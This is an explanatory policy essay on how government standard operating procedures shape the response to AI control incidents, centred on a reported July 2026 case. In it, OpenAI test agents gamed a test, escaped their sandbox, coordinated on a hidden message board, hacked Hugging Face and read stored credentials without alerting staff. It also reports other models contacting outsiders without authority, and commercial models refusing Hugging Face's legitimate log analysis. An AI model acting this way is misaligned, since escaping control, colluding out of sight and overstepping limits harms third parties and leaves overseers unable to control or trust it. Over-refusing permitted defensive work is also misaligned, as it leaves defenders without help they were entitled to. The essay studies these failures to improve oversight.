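# How government standard operating procedures would shape the response to a major AI incident

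## Why governments act through set procedures

A standard operating procedure (SOP) is a set sequence of steps that an organisation follows when it recognises a familiar kind of situation. Armies, fire services and hospitals rely on SOPs, and so do governments in emergencies. Most government emergency procedures deal with hostile states, criminals, disease or failing equipment. An AI system that broke into other people's computers or moved money without being told to would not fit any of these categories well. Officials would still have to respond with the procedures they already had, because several thousand people cannot invent a joint plan and carry it out in an afternoon. Forecasting that response, or improving it beforehand, therefore requires some theory of how large organisations behave in a crisis.

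The best-known theory grew out of the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy and a small group of advisers, the ExCom, deliberated in secret for a week and then announced a naval blockade of the island. After several days of acute danger, the Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles. The political scientist Graham Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, explained the American decision using three models of government, and in 1971 he expanded the argument into a book, *Essence of Decision*. Model I treats a government as a single person who compares the options and picks the best. Model III treats its actions as the result of bargaining among senior officials with unequal power. Model II, the organisational model, is the one relevant to emergency procedures,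 and it treats a government's actions as the output of large agencies carrying out their routines.

### Allison's organisational model

Allison begins with the division of labour. A government has too many problems for any one group to follow, so its leaders divide them among agencies. One agency tracks foreign shipping, another flies reconnaissance aircraft, and another talks to allies. Each needs some power to act on its share of the problems, and its staff will use that power to settle many matters before any minister hears of them. Over the years, the staff also come to see the world from their agency's point of view, as they hire people like themselves, read their own reports and defend their budget.

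Allison compares an agency to an American football team, in which eleven players each carry out an assigned part of a rehearsed play. If each player did whatever seemed best to him, the play would fail. Agency staff likewise rehearse SOPs in clusters. Allison calls a cluster that produces a particular action, such as fighting an enemy unit or answering an embassy's cable, a "programme", and the set of programmes an agency has ready its "repertoire". The repertoire is always short, and staff cannot rebuild a complicated programme while they are executing it. They also have to decide in advance which scenarios to rehearse for. The US Air Force's Tactical Air Command kept designing its planes and training its pilots for combat with enemy aircraft, even though they were more likely to be needed for close support of ground troops, as in Vietnam.

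A president decides which agency will run which programme, and where, and the choice can matter enormously. But the president learns about the problem from the agencies' reports and chooses among the things the agencies know how to do. On Allison's reading, Tsar Nicholas II in 1914 could order the Russian army to mobilise fully or not at all, because the army had no procedure for mobilising in part. Leaders who dislike the options can intervene, and this often disrupts a routine, but they seldom control it for long. Franklin Roosevelt complained that changing anything in the Navy was like punching a feather bed until he was exhausted and then finding it just as it was before.

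Allison argues that, given an agency's limited staff and time, a good routine works better on average than thinking each case through from scratch. But staff tend to handle unusual cases late or badly. When no existing routine fits, Allison expects them to look for a solution close to the symptom, and then close to what they are already doing. Agencies mostly change in small steps. The exceptions he allows are a budget windfall that leaders are determined to spend on change, a long budget shortage, and a failure so obvious that outsiders force reform.

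### Three cases from October 1962

The Soviet missile sites in Cuba were easy to identify from the air because the troops had built them in the layout they used at home and left them in the open. This is baffling if one thinks of the Soviet Union as a single calculating person, because a government that ships missiles across an ocean in secret should also hide them on arrival, unless it wants them found. Allison argued that the units on the ground simply built what they always built. Soviet testimony that was not available to him in the 1960s has since confirmed this and added detail. *The Fog of Organizations* (Munson 2013) recounts it from the 1999 edition of Allison's book, which he wrote with the historian Philip Zelikow. Soviet leaders had believed that the missiles would be better hidden. The troops' manuals had no instructions for camouflage, since nobody camouflaged such sites inside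 the Soviet Union, and a warhead bunker built to disguise its purpose would have failed inspection.

The American blockade shows the same thing from the leaders' side. The Navy had a detailed plan for it. Kennedy wanted to give the Soviet leaders more time to think, so on the British ambassador's advice he ordered the Navy to draw its line closer to Cuba. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, went to the Navy's command room and asked who would make the first interception, whether the ships carried Russian speakers, and what would happen if a Soviet captain refused to describe his cargo. In the version Allison first told, Admiral George Anderson, the head of the Navy, waved the Manual of Navy Regulations in McNamara's face and shouted that it was all in there. In Munson's version, Anderson asked McNamara to trust him and pointed to a large binder containing the existing plan.

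Allison went further. From the reported time and place of the first boarding, he calculated that the Navy had kept its original line, some 500 miles out, despite the president's order. He admitted that parts of the reconstruction were speculative, and historians who later studied declassified naval records rejected the charge of disobedience. The case still supports the weaker claim that the civilians found a finished plan in place and had trouble learning what it would have sailors do.

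The air strike is the most useful case for anyone who has to ask an agency for options. Most of the ExCom, including Kennedy, at first preferred a "surgical" strike on the missile sites alone. Air Force planners started from an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba, kept for contingencies such as a Soviet move on Berlin. Their proposal called for at least 500 sorties against missile sites, storage depots, airfields and, in deference to the Navy, the artillery facing the American base at Guantánamo. Because American manuals classed the Soviet missiles as "mobile", the planners concluded that only extensive bombing would be certain to hit them. On 21 October General Walter Sweeney told Kennedy that the Air Force could guarantee no more than 90 per cent success.

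In the second week, somebody re-examined the label "mobile". Crews could move and reassemble the missiles, but doing so took six days. Analysts changed the label to "movable", and planners worked out a narrower strike and added it to the list of options. Allison concluded that the 90 per cent figure had been false. That may be too harsh, since no commander can promise to destroy missiles that reconnaissance has not found. But for a week, an entry in a manual had helped to keep an option from the president. The mistake may also have done some good by steering Kennedy towards a blockade, which left the Soviet leaders a way to back down.

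### Bendor and Hammond's criticism

Scholars still disagree about Allison's book, despite better archives. Bernstein reviewed the 1999 edition in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* and judged that it neither explains the crisis nor fixes some of the first edition's conceptual faults. The political scientists Bendor and Hammond (1992) give the most thorough account of those faults in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, which mainly criticizes the book's logic rather than its history.

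They object that Allison tested the organisational model against a weak version of the rational one. His rational government usually has one goal, makes one choice at one moment, faces no uncertainty and hardly considers how its adversary will respond. Rational choice theory requires none of these assumptions, so the failure of this version to explain the 1962 missile crisis doesn't show that rational explanations fail in general. They also find the organisational model hard to distinguish from the bargaining one, because Allison's agencies defend their territory and shape the options they present to suit themselves, which looks a lot like bureaucratic politics.

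Bendor and Hammond's main argument shows that simple rules need not produce simple or predictable behaviour. Allison had inferred that because people in organisations follow simple rules, what an agency does tomorrow will differ only marginally from what it does today. But consider the rule that the next value of *x* is 3.7 × *x* × (1 − *x*), which involves no randomness and depends only on the previous value. Starting from 0.4, it gives 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444, 0.913, 0.293 and so on, and never settles. Similarly, "tit for tat", the strategy of cooperating once and then copying the other player's last move, yields permanent peace with one partner and permanent hostility with another, because the partners' moves differ. Chess has only six kinds of piece, each with a few legal moves, but there are too many possible games for anyone ever to play them all.

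Another of Bendor and Hammond's examples is more relevant to emergencies. Some bodies, such as courts, have so many rules that several apply to the same case, and the conditions attached to each rule are vague. A lawyer may know every precedent that could bind a judge and still be unable to predict which one the judge will choose. Bendor and Hammond therefore propose a stricter test for the organisational model, in which the analyst has to say in advance which rule officials will invoke. Finding afterwards that an action followed from some rule proves little. An AI incident would immediately raise the question of which rules to use, since officials could reasonably start from those on cyberattacks, crime, espionage or industrial accidents.

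Bendor and Hammond also argue that organisations do not have the same limits as the people who work in them. A person attends to one thing at a time, but an agency can give each part of a problem to a different specialist. An agency that employs several professions can find a new idea simply by listening to a less familiar one. It can also duplicate work on purpose, as the US Navy did when it had several teams separately develop a key component of its Polaris missile. If *n* teams work independently and each has a probability *p* of finishing on time, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For three teams with *p* = 0.5, that is 87.5 per cent. For the same reason, it would be better to have two offices that can each receive reports of AI incidents, provided they do not both depend on the same phone call from the same company.

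Much of Allison's account survives this critique. Bendor and Hammond say that their argument is theoretical and that they make no claim about which rules real agencies follow. They rate his treatment of the organisational model among the strongest parts of the book, and they don't dispute his observation that leaders get their options and most of their information from agencies, in the forms those agencies are used to producing. But their critique removes the grounds for assuming that a government's behaviour can be inferred directly from its manuals, or that procedure makes a government stupid. Someone preparing for an AI incident should still read the manuals, but should treat which one officials will use as an open question until they have watched those officials try to respond.

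### Routine emergencies and crises

People who train emergency managers have looked more closely at the unusual cases that Allison says routines handle badly. LoBianco, in an article for Harvard Kennedy School, describes the work of Herman Leonard and Arnold Howitt, who have run courses there for emergency leaders since 2002. They distinguish routine emergencies from crises. Even a large hurricane or forest fire is routine if responders have faced that kind of event before, have trained and stocked up for it, and have reviewed how they did last time. A crisis is new enough that this preparation fails.

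An emergency can be novel in three ways. It can be of a known kind but far exceed the scale that anyone planned for, as the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 did. It can be unprecedented. Or it can combine several emergencies, as when the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan set off the Fukushima nuclear disaster. *Leadership in Routine Emergencies and Crises* (Howitt, Leonard and Giles, 2017) places emergencies on a spectrum of novelty, which seems right, since most real events mix the familiar with the strange.

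Routine emergencies and crises call for different leadership. In a routine emergency, the commander is an expert who gives orders down a hierarchy and carries out existing plans quickly. In a crisis, nobody is an expert in the whole problem, so leaders have to consult widely, work with agencies they rarely deal with, improvise, and expect some of what they try to be wrong. LoBianco reports Howitt as saying that the hard part is getting people to notice in the moment that they have moved from a routine emergency into a crisis. Expertise can make this harder, because experts are good at seeing familiar patterns.

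An AI incident could be novel in all three of these ways, and the first few might well be. Planning ahead can still help, because much of what goes wrong in a novel event is ordinary, such as nobody knowing whom to call, who may give the order, or whether the law allows it. Officials can settle those matters beforehand in a playbook, a written plan for one kind of emergency that sets out what triggers the plan, who acts, with what authority and in what order. They can do this without knowing what the AI system will have done.

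### How procedures fail and how they help

The simplest way a procedure can fail is that nobody starts it. Every procedure has a trigger, a condition written in advance, and someone has to recognize that the facts meet it. In September 1962, American shipping analysts noted that two Soviet lumber ships with large hatches had arrived in Cuba riding high in the water. They inferred that the cargo must be bulky for its weight. But they knew the Soviet Union was short of ships, so the odd choice of vessel did not strike them as a warning, and they filed the observation with other shipping information. Forty years later, as Munson recalls, senior American officials in Iraq resisted the word "insurgency", and the military was slow to adapt to the war it was fighting.

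Officials may also start the wrong procedure. Health authorities first mistook COVID-19 for a more familiar kind of outbreak, which LoBianco counts among the causes of its rapid spread. In 1962 Kennedy told the State Department to open talks with Turkey about removing American missiles there, and his diplomats made the order part of an older plan that would have taken years. Following the wrong procedure can be harder to correct than having no procedure, because meetings are taking place and people feel that the problem is being handled. If officials mistook an AI system acting on its own for a foreign hacking operation, they might spend their first days looking for a government to blame while the system kept running.

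Even the right procedure can run too slowly. On 12 September 1962 a CIA agent in Cuba saw the rear of a strategic missile. Such reports usually took nine to twelve days to reach Washington, and hurrying them would have put agents in danger. On 4 October officials decided to send a spy plane over western Cuba, but the successful flight didn't take place until 14 October. The CIA and the Air Force spent much of those ten days disputing whose pilots should fly. Bendor and Hammond could fairly call this a fight over territory as much as a slow routine. Each delay made sense to the people who caused it. Ten days would be a very long time in an AI incident where the software to be contained can act at any hour and copy itself.

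Set procedures also have advantages despite these failures, starting with speed. The Navy had begun the opening stage of its blockade before Kennedy announced it on television on the evening of 22 October. It could do so only because officers had already written the plan.

Procedures also let people who have never met act together. The response to the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 had to involve about fifty federal agencies, as well as governors and local officials in five states. The agencies ranged from the State Department, in case oil reached Cuba, to the Food and Drug Administration, which had to say when fishing in the Gulf was safe again. Juliette Kayyem, a deputy to the national incident commander, organised much of this coordination during the response. Listing in advance who must take part saves some of that work.

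Restraint is the advantage that people most often overlook. Munson stresses that large organisations exist to reduce variation, so an airline has failed if its passengers need to know the pilot's name. In an emergency, that consistency can stop a frightened or overconfident official from doing something drastic. A procedure can require a second signature, a legal opinion or a minimum of evidence before anyone cuts off a service or moves forces. But it will contain such checks only if the people who write it include them. In the command room, McNamara was in effect asking whether the people who wrote the Navy's procedures had done so.

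### What counts as an AI control incident

Which procedure starts, if any, depends heavily on what officials call the event. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) supplied a set of terms in October 2026. The terms use "SI" because of the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September. The order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their writing but kept the legal definition of AI, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

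NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test advanced AI agents, which are AI systems that can act on their own to pursue a goal. An *AI control incident* (the agencies write "SI control incident") is an event in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break explicit or implicit limits the operator set to define the task or keep humans in charge. It may happen in development, testing or ordinary use, and need not affect anyone outside the company. A *near miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

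The agencies call an action "uninstructed" when neither the operator nor any adversary directed it. If an attacker hides a command in a web page and an agent reads and obeys it, which is known as prompt injection, the agent has followed an instruction, though a hostile one. The agencies would not treat its action as the primary cause of a control incident. They say the same of a model that someone deliberately built with a hidden backdoor.

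NIST, NSA and CISA then draw a distinction that much of the government's response will depend on. In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or the information in it is the *target*, while in a control incident the AI system is the *source*. An event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network without being instructed to. A control incident can also have no cyber element, and the agencies mention agents that operate physical machinery, contact outsiders or make payments without authority. Some invented cases show how incidents would be classified.

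| Event | AI control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden command on a web page leads an agent to copy out customer files | No, an adversary instructed it | Yes |
| An agent breaks into an outside server to finish its task, though nobody told it to | Yes | Yes |
| An agent with legitimate access to a company account makes a large payment that nobody authorised | Yes | Not necessarily |
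| An agent finds a gap in its test environment, and staff close the gap before it gets out | Near miss, if it had broken no limit by then | Not necessarily |

The distinction matters in practice because cyber responders learn to protect the victim and look for the intruder. When the source is an AI system, they need to attend to more than the victim's network. The system may be running on the computers of its developer, the company that trains it and usually runs it. The people best able to stop it may work for the developer, hundreds of miles from the damage, and may not know about it.

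*Loss of control* is more serious than a control incident. It means that an AI system is operating outside anyone's control and regaining control would be costly or impossible. An agent that gets around its limits for an hour before an engineer shuts it down has caused a control incident. It would be loss of control if the agent had copied itself to machines nobody could find.

Under all of these definitions, whether an event is a control incident depends on whether somebody instructed the agent, and often nobody knows that in the first hours. An intrusion looks much the same to the owner of a hacked server whether a criminal, a foreign intelligence service or an unsupervised AI agent is behind it, and the most readily available procedure is the one for hackers.

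## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing AI models when they broke into the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to. Hugging Face runs a website where programmers store and share AI models and datasets. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, describe this as the first publicly known case in which AI models carried out a whole attack on an uninvolved company by themselves. In a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign reported in 2025, by contrast, people had directed Claude, a model made by Anthropic. A later Anthropic model had broken out of a test environment, but only because a simulated user told it to, and it did not attack anyone.

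OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full capabilities, and had put them in a test environment that was supposed to have no direct access to the internet. The models escaped, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to look for them. This was both a cyberattack and an AI control incident, in the terms that US agencies adopted three months later. But Hugging Face's staff could see only the cyberattack, and the people at OpenAI who could have stopped the models did not connect them with the attack until 20 July.

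### Reconciling the dates and numbers

Published dates for the incident do not all agree, because the two companies released their accounts in instalments and journalists supplied missing details in between. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. The 16 July entry comes from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and the last entry comes from CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026).

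| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to agents misbehaving in its research network. They let the test continue |
| 5 July | Staff find that an internal software service is compromised, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8–9 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack and says it has told law enforcement |
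| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the test |
| 20 July | The companies compare evidence and find the connection |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups publish their reviews |
| 25 September | OpenAI discloses that agents also accessed data on US government websites |

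Press accounts usually start the incident on 9 July, when the agent tried to escape, according to Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). OpenAI's log shows agents reaching an outside website earlier, at 00:06 UTC on 8 July (the evening of 7 July in California). The attack on Hugging Face came later, lasting from 11 to 13 July according to both OpenAI's log and Thomas Wolf, a Hugging Face co-founder who spoke to Reuters. But 9 July is a reasonable starting date for the attack on outsiders, because on that day agents broke into a program run by a customer of another company, Modal.

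It is harder to say when OpenAI found out, because it did so in stages. Reuters' sources said that staff spotted clues over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. OpenAI says the alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, more than eight days after the first break-in at Hugging Face, and that staff found evidence of a connection on 20 July. Reuters also reported that the companies first communicated on or around 20 July, whereas OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July. Both could be right, since on 17 July OpenAI was only asking, as a customer, whether the hack had affected its data.

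The reported number of agents rose from one to several hundred as the investigation went on. In August OpenAI let three outside researchers work at its offices for a total of six days. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used an unapproved message board to help one another cheat on the test, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had named only two models, but a company can run many copies of a model at once, and each copy working on its own task is a separate agent. OpenAI gave no figure of its own but told reporters that the researchers' number was accurate, according to the Washington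 Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

Those numbers cover only 7 to 13 July because OpenAI had asked the reviewers to look only at events in that week, Fortune (2026) reported. In September, *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story carried by CNA, cited researchers who said that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May. OpenAI's August report had described some use of other people's Hugging Face credentials in May, but OpenAI said it had no evidence of a link to the July attack. Even if there was no link, the earlier activity makes the July attack look less like an isolated event.

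### What OpenAI's staff saw before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before 11 July. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, concluded that the company had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the cybersecurity test and also found the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. They probably thought the test explained the scanning, since a test of hacking skill is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking.

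The response on 5 July was more vigorous. Staff investigating the failure of an internal software service found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, kept a copy of its storage, revoked credentials and rebuilt it with new restrictions. They also told the vendor about the flaw. Two days later the cybersecurity tests were running again. The staff had handled the compromised server competently and closed the flaw that the agents had used up to then. But the same kind of agents resumed the same kind of test and found other flaws within days. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of detection and response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered, although responders had come across it a week earlier.

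Staff followed the pattern Allison described, each time identifying a familiar kind of event and running the procedure for it. Even the call to Hugging Face on 17 July followed the sensible routine for a customer whose supplier has had a break-in. None of these routines included asking whether OpenAI's own models might be the intruder, and the information did not reach people who might have asked. Four people who knew OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company often ran several tests at once, producing so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up.

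None of the 1,200 agents alerted OpenAI's staff, and only a handful considered it, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). In many of their written notes, the agents acknowledged that hacking real companies was not part of the assignment. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, and then that its peers were doing it and it should continue. In an ordinary company, a plan involving 700 people would have a good chance of leaking to management.

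OpenAI's responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. Meanwhile, agents were still extending their access inside OpenAI. They read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some belonging to the company's monitoring tool. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models, and on 25 July OpenAI ended all training and use of the main model. It announced on 28 July that it had deactivated the model, and on 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family, which staff had overlooked. OpenAI therefore took ten days to find everything it needed to shut down, even though it was searching its own systems.

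OpenAI has since begun writing a procedure for responding to misbehaving models. It will list the kinds of behaviour that staff must escalate, grade them by severity, and specify who may pause a test or isolate a system. The company admits that its agents' actions did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents.

### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face detected the attack without help from OpenAI or any government. It uses language models to sift its security alerts, and several signals together exposed the intruder. Staff then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Staff could have acted sooner, since the agents had moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Among other improvements, the company later ensured that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

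The company had also kept a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. Reading it by hand would have taken days, so staff asked commercial AI models to analyse it, but the models refused. The analysis required showing them real attack commands, which their safety rules could not distinguish from an attacker's request for help. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face's staff finished the analysis in hours with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could download and run on their own computers.

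The refusals came from a rule that makes sense for most requests but did not provide for this case. The problem is fairly easy to fix. OpenAI already had a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller use of its models, and it admitted Hugging Face after the attack. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, which also keeps stolen credentials from leaving the company's systems. It did not argue that commercial models should drop their safeguards.

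In its disclosure on 16 July, Hugging Face correctly reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack. It did not know which model the agents used, but suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or a downloadable model without any. Both suggestions assume that a person had directed the agents at their target. After OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said that the company had suspected a leading AI developer because the agent was so sophisticated (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The disclosure does not mention this suspicion.

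Preserved evidence linked the two investigations. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and told Hugging Face to change them. Hugging Face replied that it had already changed two of them during its own response, and that its investigation had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found that name. If it was before 16 July, a phone call could have solved the case several days sooner.

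### Whether the FBI knew before OpenAI

Reuters reported that OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it and called the FBI. Both companies' statements support this order of events. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it had reported the attack to law enforcement, and OpenAI later said it discovered the attack on 19 and 20 July. Law enforcement therefore had a report at least three days before OpenAI knew that its models were involved.

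The evidence that this authority was the FBI is weaker. Reuters cited one unnamed person, while Hugging Face mentioned only "law enforcement agencies". The FBI declined to comment. An OpenAI spokeswoman said that Reuters' story contained several inaccuracies but did not respond when asked what they were. The word "notice" could also mislead, because OpenAI's staff had noticed agents misbehaving on the company's own network in June but had missed the attack on someone else's.

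The FBI's next steps are unknown. Reuters could not establish whether it opened an investigation, and as late as 29 July Forlini could not confirm whether or when Hugging Face had called. If FBI investigators started work by 16 July, they were working from a report of a crime by an unknown hacker. No published account suggests that anyone in government identified the source before OpenAI did.

### What other public bodies did

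Neither Hugging Face's disclosure nor OpenAI's announcement mentions CISA, the agency that helps American organisations defend themselves against cyberattacks. OpenAI's account of its response doesn't mention CISA either, though it names lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood Research and the affected companies. CISA may have helped in private. Chris Krebs, a former director of the agency, advised companies in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* to find out whether they could spot an AI operating inside their networks and shut it down fast.

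The White House's first known reaction came on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. An official told Rozen that the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, but did not say who had briefed him or what monitoring involved (*Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*, 2026). The following week, reporters asked Trump whether he was considering controls on AI. Speaking of the developers, he said he did not want "to restrict them from doing great work here" (The Daily Signal, *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls*). On 4 August, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told a security conference that the administration had tried to avoid making its recent executive order on AI regulatory (CyberScoop, 2026). He wanted industry and government to share information, and warned that overly prescriptive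 rules could be obsolete within 48 hours (CIO Dive).

The administration had already taken steps to control powerful models before the incident. In June it had blocked two Anthropic models for several weeks on national security grounds, and it had asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, one of the two models later involved in the attack. The president had also ordered reviews of the most powerful models before their public release. These steps all concerned products intended for customers. The model that did most of the hacking was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a review tied to release would not have covered it. Covino and colleagues recommend applying the June order's voluntary framework as soon as a company starts using a model internally. They add that state reporting laws probably did not cover the incident either.

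Congress reacted quickly but had little information of its own. Within days, a Democrat and a Republican in the House proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, according to a Reuters story posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. On 31 July, the chairman and the senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, in a letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). They were troubled that OpenAI had failed to detect the attack as it happened, and that safeguards on commercial models could hinder defenders. The letter's footnotes cite OpenAI's announcement and three news articles, but no government source. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, briefed lawmakers in the following weeks. CyberScoop reported that Senator Josh Hawley later demanded internal communications and technical records by 1 October, and that OpenAI replied that it had already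 investigated extensively and published the results.

Others wanted a public authority to establish the facts. On 30 July the advocacy group ARI (2026) and AI policy specialists wrote to Trump, urging him to open an investigation with independent auditors. They copied the letter to Kratsios, Cairncross, the acting attorney general, and the secretaries of commerce and homeland security, any of whom could have claimed responsibility for part of the matter. Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general announced a state investigation on 24 August.

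In September, OpenAI disclosed that its continuing review had found its agents interacting in unexpected ways with several government websites. The agents had accessed public information on two sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, as well as Census Bureau data. OpenAI said it found no use of SEC credentials, no access to private information and no sign of a compromise. As far as anyone knows, the agents did no harm, but the public learned of their activity from the developer, two months after the first announcement.

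Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, is not known to have taken part in the response to the Hugging Face attack. Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?* reports that, in the week of OpenAI's announcement, AISI said a model it was testing had tried to hack its test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a more serious case that followed on 28 July. A security alert showed data leaving a test system through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a public software project. They ended every run of the test and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

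AISI later found that agents had targeted real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Staff had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped, and a volunteer who maintained the software had rejected the code. General security monitoring raised the alert, as it had at OpenAI, after the bad behaviour had gone on for three days. AISI staff then stopped everything in an hour, whereas OpenAI staff had let a test continue in June and took more than five hours to begin stopping one in July. AISI's operation was much smaller, and having read about OpenAI's incident a week earlier may have helped its staff.

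### An easy case for governments

The attack did little damage considering how far the agents got. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of its code. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers the public, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. The agents were seeking test answers, which they could get without breaking anything. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's investigation, observed that the agent issued every destructive command to the company's cloud services in a mode that only simulates the result. One agent kept using stolen access but refrained from deleting or restarting systems because of what it called "huge ethical risks", not because of any procedure at either company.

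OpenAI also cooperated. It told the public a day after finding the connection, worked with Hugging Face, shut down its own model and opened some of its records to outsiders. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing further that was important to their conclusions. But Hawley complained that the company should have given outsiders more, and OpenAI had chosen which week they could examine. OpenAI was preparing for a possible stock market flotation, which makes its openness more impressive. Another developer facing a flotation or a lawsuit might choose to say less, so officials would be unwise to plan on such openness.

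Finally, the attack on Hugging Face was over by 13 July, three days before the earliest date a public authority is known to have heard of it. No official had to decide whether to order a shutdown or warn other companies while the agents were still breaking in. But when law enforcement had the report on 16 July, the agents were still free to work inside OpenAI's network, and they continued until the 19th.

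## Getting the first report to the government

Officials cannot start a procedure until someone tells them about an incident. In the July attack, law enforcement heard from the victim, and as far as anyone knows, only after the agents had finished. The first report of an AI control incident could come from the developer, a victim, an outside evaluator, an employee acting alone or an intelligence agency. Each sees a different part of the event and has different reasons to delay reporting it.

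### Who might report, and what would delay them

The developer can see the most because it holds the logs and knows what it asked the model to do, but its staff first have to notice the incident. In July 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The police complained of a delay of about two months. Almost all of that time passed before anyone at Anthropic knew, so a legal deadline that ran from discovery would hardly have shortened the delay.

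Once staff know about an incident, the company's lawyers have reasons to be cautious about reporting it. Hoefer points out that a candid report sets out what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which would interest a plaintiff or prosecutor. The company may also have no routine for telling the government. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no information on any OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents. OpenAI and its main competitors had agreed to share news of threats and dangerous capabilities with one another, but sharing it among themselves does not inform the government.

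A victim may notice an incident sooner but usually cannot tell where it came from, so it reports a hack to the police, as Hugging Face did. A victim may also notice nothing. In May and August 2026, another Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. An incomplete application from an AI looks much like any other, and no published account suggests that the department had noticed anything odd. A victim that suspects an AI company may not know whom to contact there. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to set up a channel for outsiders to report control incidents to them.

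Outside evaluators see only what the developer shows them, often under a confidentiality agreement. They also tend to write up models' bad behaviour as research. A few months before the July attack, METR reported that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests. This was a good warning, but nobody in government was required to act on it.

An employee who reports an incident risks their career and may not know whether the event is serious enough to report. California's law protects "covered employees", whom the text on FindLaw defines as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who only repairs a compromised server might not qualify. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a company that ignores its reporting duty breaks state law, which triggers other protections. Those protections help only if the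 company was required to report the event.

Intelligence agencies may be the only source when a foreign developer hides an incident. American agencies mostly focus on foreign targets and face legal limits on watching American companies, so they are less likely to detect an incident at home. Analysts will want a second source before they warn anyone. They must then decide how much they can tell people without security clearances, including the engineers who could act on the warning, without exposing how they got the information.

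### What the law requires

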